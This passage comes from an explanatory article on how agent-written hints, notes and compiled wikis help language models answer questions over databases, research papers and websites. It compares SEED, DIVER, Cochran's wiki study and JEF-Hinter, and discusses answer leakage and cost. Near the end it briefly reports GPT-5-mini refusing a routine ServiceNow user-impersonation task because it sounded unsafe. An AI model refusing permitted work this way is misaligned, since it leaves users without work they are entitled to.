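Scores have risen since then, and *LEAF-SQL* (2026) reached 71.6 percent on the hidden test using GPT-4o, but researchers still rely heavily on the hints. Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *DIVER* that only five of 52 methods on BIRD's leaderboard had a reported result without hints. In October 2026, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) still gave GPT-5.1 the hints. Someone asking about a company's sales usually has no expert available to write them.

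### Hints that an agent writes

*SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) used models to write the hints. The system first picks out the words in a question that could refer to a column or a value. If a question mentions Fremont, the column names don't show whether that is a county, a city or a school district, so the system runs small queries that list the distinct values in the likely columns and search for similar spellings. A model then writes the hint from the results, the database's structure, its description files and five training questions with their human-written hints.

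Yun and Lee tested the hints with several text-to-SQL systems, which are the reader agents here. The table shows the percentage of BIRD's 1,534 development questions each system answered correctly. GPT-4o wrote one set of SEED's hints, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the other.

| Reader | No hints | Human-written | SEED, GPT-4o | SEED, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS, with tests of its queries | 54.7 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
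| CHESS, with a step that selects columns | 49.6 | 60.4 | 54.8 | 53.7 |
| RSL-SQL | 54.5 | 65.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| CodeS-15B | 44.4 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| CodeS-7B | 41.9 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| DAIL-SQL | 35.5 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On average, human-written hints added 12.5 points and GPT-4o's added 9.0. SEED's self-written hints helped DAIL-SQL and CodeS a lot, but the version of CHESS that tests its queries gained at most 1.6 points. CHESS already has an agent that looks up values and descriptions in the database, so the hints probably added little information that it couldn't find itself.

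The format of the hints also mattered. DeepSeek's hints often explained how to join two tables, but the human-written ones didn't. When Yun and Lee removed these explanations, CHESS improved from 54.1 to 55.5 percent, while CodeS-15B fell from 57.7 to 56.4 percent. Yun and Lee suggest that CHESS's developers had tuned its prompts to the style of BIRD's hints.

SEED's hints draw partly on human work, because the agent that wrote them saw human-written examples and descriptions. One BIRD hint defines an abnormally high blood measurement as a value of at least 52. People had already written the normal range in the database's description file, so the agent only had to find it.

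DIVER, Nan and colleagues' system, explores the database in more depth. It splits the question into parts and investigates each for up to five rounds, using eight tools that can list a column's values, look for similar ones or read its description. This way it can discover that the database stores "state special school" as "SSS", which a search for similar words would easily miss. Another agent then turns the findings into a hint.

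These hints raised accuracy on BIRD from 32.1 to 43.0 percent for GPT-4o and from 45.2 to 49.5 percent for CodeS-7B. On Spider, an older benchmark, their effect ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.1. Spider's databases are small and clearly labelled, so the hints had little to explain, and the extra text could distract the model.

A smaller test on 154 BIRD questions suggests that looking things up helped more than reasoning did. When a model reasoned about the question without looking anything up, accuracy rose only from 30.5 to 32.5 percent, or three questions. The full system reached 48.7 percent, but it seems to have used a different model to write the queries, so the gap can't all be attributed to the lookups.

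Writing up the findings also helped. The reader got 49.4 percent right with the long version of the hint but only 43.5 percent with the raw record of the search, slightly less than with no hint. The raw record included every wrong turn the agent had taken.

### When the expert has seen the answer

Nan and colleagues also found that many of BIRD's human-written hints overlap heavily with the reference query, which they call answer leakage. In the school meals example, the hint contains the exact calculation that the query needs. This leakage is unsurprising because BIRD's annotators wrote the reference queries and recorded any outside knowledge they used for each one. Experts then checked that the question and the hint were enough to produce the query, and corrected the hint if they weren't.

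The human-written hints have an unfair advantage in a comparison with SEED or DIVER because the people who wrote them had seen the reference query, while the agents in SEED and DIVER have to write their hints without it.

A leaked hint can also reveal which of several reasonable readings of a question the benchmark accepts. In *Knowledge-to-SQL*, Hong, Yuan and colleagues (2024) show a similar question about school meals, where the reference query also divides one column by another. A hint to use a column with the percentage of eligible pupils counted as unhelpful, though that choice seems sensible. They trained a model to write hints, partly by favouring human-written hints whose every part appeared in the reference query. This may raise the benchmark score by teaching the model what annotators tend to write, which is less useful for a new database.

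The stronger evidence that the hints gave an advantage is that the people who prepared them had the answer available. Any hint that names the right column will overlap with a query that uses it, even if its writer never saw the query, so overlap alone doesn't prove that a hint is unfair.

Nan and colleagues tried to measure the effect with CodeS-7B. A version trained with hints scored 57.2 percent when it had them and 41.7 percent in a test without leakage. A version trained without hints scored 45.0 percent in the same test. So the score fell by 15 points partly because the model had learned to depend on hints, and probably also because it lost real help along with the leaked answers.

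This affects SEED's results too. Yun and Lee's table lists CodeS-7B at 41.9 percent without hints, which suggests that they used the version trained to expect hints. SEED's gain would be about 11 points instead of 15 if it were measured against the 45.2 percent that Nan and colleagues report for the version trained without hints.

The human-written hints are also at a disadvantage because some are missing or wrong. Yun and Lee checked all the development questions and found that 148 had no hint and 105 had an incorrect one. One wrong hint gave a value as "restricted" when the database had "Restricted". Correcting the 105 hints raised CodeS-15B's accuracy on those questions from 44.8 to 54.3 percent. We therefore can't tell from BIRD whether experts or agents write better hints, but the gains over having no hints are good evidence that having an agent look through the database helps some readers.

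### A compiled wiki compared with search

An agent that reads a compiled wiki may never open the original documents, unlike a database query, which gets its answer from the original data. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared such a wiki with ordinary retrieval on 24 research papers about AI law and ethics, climate science and precision medicine. Claude Opus 4.7 built the wiki and answered 13 questions with each system. The retrieval system searched once and passed the five best passages to the model. With the wiki, an agent had up to 30 turns to list the pages and open the ones it chose.

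Cochran registered three predictions in May 2026:

- The wiki would score at least two points higher, out of ten, for connecting papers and for organising the answer. Four of the questions tested this.
- Retrieval would do at least as well on basing answers on the sources, which three questions about single facts tested.
- The wiki would cost more to build but less to use.

(The wiki had started answering questions 77 minutes before the registration was official, but the questions and scoring rules were already fixed.)

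GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the answers on a scale without being told which system had written them. They didn't check the answers against known correct ones, so the study has no accuracy figures. After seeing the results, Cochran added a retrieval system that splits each question into two to five smaller ones and searches for each. The table's scores average both judges' ratings on the four questions for the first prediction, while the other rows cover all 13 questions.

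| Measure | One search | Several searches | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting papers (out of 10) | 3.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Organisation (out of 10) | 7.9 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Words per answer | 385 | 604 | 740 |
| Tokens per question | 6,000 | 38,000 | 127,000 |

The wiki was much better than a single search at connecting papers, but its lead in organisation was only 1.6 points, short of the predicted two. Retrieval with several searches nearly closed both gaps using less than a third of the wiki's tokens. Cochran didn't control for answer length, and longer answers have more room to mention several papers. Cochran had also written eight of the 13 questions to suit the wiki and only three to suit retrieval.

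The prediction about single facts barely held, with retrieval ahead by an average of 0.7 points on how closely answers stuck to their sources. GPT-5.4 scored retrieval higher, while Gemini scored the wiki higher. Across all the answers, the two judges' rankings on this measure were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

Cochran also checked whether the answers' citations supported their claims. The first version of the paper reported a large advantage for the wiki, based on an automated scorer. Two people then labelled 100 of the claims. Both found 78 percent of retrieval's claims supported, while one found 78 percent of the wiki's supported and the other 86 percent, so there is no clear difference. Their labels also exposed an error in the scorer, which had cut off every passage after 1,500 characters, shortening nearly all the retrieved passages and none of the wiki's. When Cochran reran the scorer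 with the full text, it rated 54 percent of retrieval's cited claims and 42 percent of the wiki's as supported.

The comparison also favors the wiki because its citations lead to pages that the same model wrote. If a page misreports a paper and the answer repeats the error, the citation still counts as good support. Cochran didn't check the pages against the papers.

### Why other wiki studies disagree

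Cochran discusses several studies whose results differ, seemingly in large part because the agents get the notes in different ways. Huerta put an entire wiki into the model's input and reused the processed text for each question. This method scored 4.38 out of 5 over 6,800 questions, compared with 4.08 for retrieval, but fell behind retrieval when the collection was larger. Bailing Zhang had a search system pick out wiki pages for 28 questions about university grants in China. Searching the wiki found more of the right citations and needed much less input than searching the original documents.

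Cochran's agent instead had to browse the wiki to find what it needed. Each turn added text to its input, and the agent had to process all of that input again on the next turn because the test didn't reuse processed text. Most of the difference in cost could therefore come from the browsing, even if the pages were efficient.

The studies also used different documents, questions, models and search methods, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Ming and colleagues' test of LLM-Wiki, described earlier, is better evidence that the pages themselves can help, because it kept the same search agent and changed only the pages.

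### How many questions pay for the notes

Writing notes costs money once, and using them may save some each time. If W is the extra cost of writing them and s is the saving per question, the notes have paid for themselves after

N = W / s

questions. Suppose the kettle shop spends $12 on having an agent write notes from the rulebook and a person check them. Answering an email costs 4 cents if the agent reads the whole rulebook and 1 cent if it reads the notes. The saving is 3 cents, so the notes pay for themselves after 400 emails.

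The break-even point depends heavily on what the notes are compared with. If the shop already has a search system that answers an email for 1.2 cents, the notes save only 0.2 cents per email, and the shop needs 6,000 emails to break even. If keeping the notes current costs $3 a month, the shop also needs 1,500 emails a month to cover the updates.

In Cochran's test, s was negative because the wiki used about 121,000 more tokens per question than a single search, so no number of questions could make up for the tokens used to build it. Building the wiki took 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the search index. Most of the 905 million were repeated text, which providers charge much less for, and counting them at the discounted rate reduces the total to the equivalent of at least 136 million. Even if the wiki had then used no tokens to answer questions, it would have saved only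 6,000 tokens per question and needed more than 22,000 questions to make up for building it.

Notes that save no tokens can still be worth writing if they improve answers. If the shop's notes prevented one $5 mistake in every 1,000 emails, they would save another 0.5 cents per email. The saving compared with search would rise from 0.2 to 0.7 cents per email, and the notes would pay for themselves after about 1,700 emails instead of 6,000.

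### Hints from past attempts on the web

Sometimes the useful knowledge isn't in any document. In *JEF-Hinter*, Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) had a model write hints from records of agents using websites, including failed attempts. The contents of one web page can take up more than 10,000 tokens, so a model first picks out the decisive steps, and the system keeps the page contents only around those. The hint-writing model then produces a short hint and a description of when to use it. In one task, an agent kept losing its earlier selections in a list, and the hint was to hold down the Ctrl key while clicking.

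The table compares these hints with official documentation and human-written hints. The numbers are average rewards between 0 and 1. WorkArena-L1 covers office tasks in ServiceNow, and WebArena-Lite covers several kinds of website.

| Reader and benchmark | No hints | Documentation | Human-written | From past attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, WorkArena-L1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
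| GPT-5-mini, WorkArena-L1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-nano, WebArena-Lite | 0.23 | 0.20 | – | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena-Lite | 0.32 | 0.33 | – | 0.34 |

GPT-5-mini wrote the hints, so its own gain on WorkArena-L1, from 0.61 to 0.68, didn't depend on hints from a stronger model. The differences on WebArena-Lite are small compared with the standard error of 0.03. Most of the hints came from other versions of the same tasks, which is realistic for an office that repeats its work. When Nekoei and colleagues allowed only hints from different tasks, agents still improved on WorkArena-L1 but not clearly on WebArena-Lite.

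The comparison with human-written hints is unfair to the human writers because they covered only 16 goals, which were especially difficult and mostly ones where the automatic hints had failed. The result shows that it is easier to cover many tasks automatically, but not that agents write better hints for a given task.

Nekoei and colleagues also tried eight ways of searching ServiceNow's documentation, which has about 61,000 pages. They compared keyword search with search by meaning, the task's own wording with a query written by a model, and whole pages with short sections. GPT-5-mini's reward ranged from 0.59 to 0.64 across the eight setups and was 0.61 without documentation. The simplest setup, which ran a keyword search on the task's own wording and returned whole pages, did best. If the eight setups are about equally good, its lead is partly luck.

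The documentation explained what the software's features do but rarely which buttons to press. It made a clear difference in one task, where the agent had to "impersonate" another user. GPT-5-mini often refused because impersonation sounded unsafe, until the documentation showed that it was a normal ServiceNow feature.

### Replacing a source or pointing to it

A note can replace its source or tell the reader where to look. If a note says "Customers can return faulty goods within 60 days of delivery", an agent can use it to answer an email without opening the shop's rulebook. A note that says "The time limits for faulty goods are on page 12" only points to the passage. The first note saves the agent from reading the page each time, but it becomes wrong as soon as the shop changes the limit. The note about page 12 still works after that change, unless someone moves the passage.

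The hints for database questions mostly show where to find an answer instead of stating it. The school meals hint names the columns to divide but leaves the numbers in the database, so it remains useful when next year's figures arrive. A note recording Alameda County's highest rate would answer this one question faster but would soon be out of date. Cochran's wiki, by contrast, replaced its sources, since the agent could open only the wiki pages. GPT-5.4 mentioned paraphrasing or a loss of precision in the wiki's answers in its comments on six of the 13 questions. CorpusMap, described in the first section, gives its reader both a summary and links to the original documents.

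A mistake is sometimes easier to notice in a note that points to its source than in one that replaces it, because the agent still has to use the source. If a hint has "restricted" where the database has "Restricted", the query may return nothing, which can prompt the agent to check the spelling. An agent relying on a note that replaces its source gets no such warning unless it opens the source anyway. Mistakes in a hint can still go unnoticed, though. If it names the wrong column, the query may return a believable wrong number.

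The kettle shop could write the note "Faulty goods: 60 days from delivery (rulebook, page 12)". An agent could then approve a refund in week five from the note alone, but check page 12 before refusing one in week ten.
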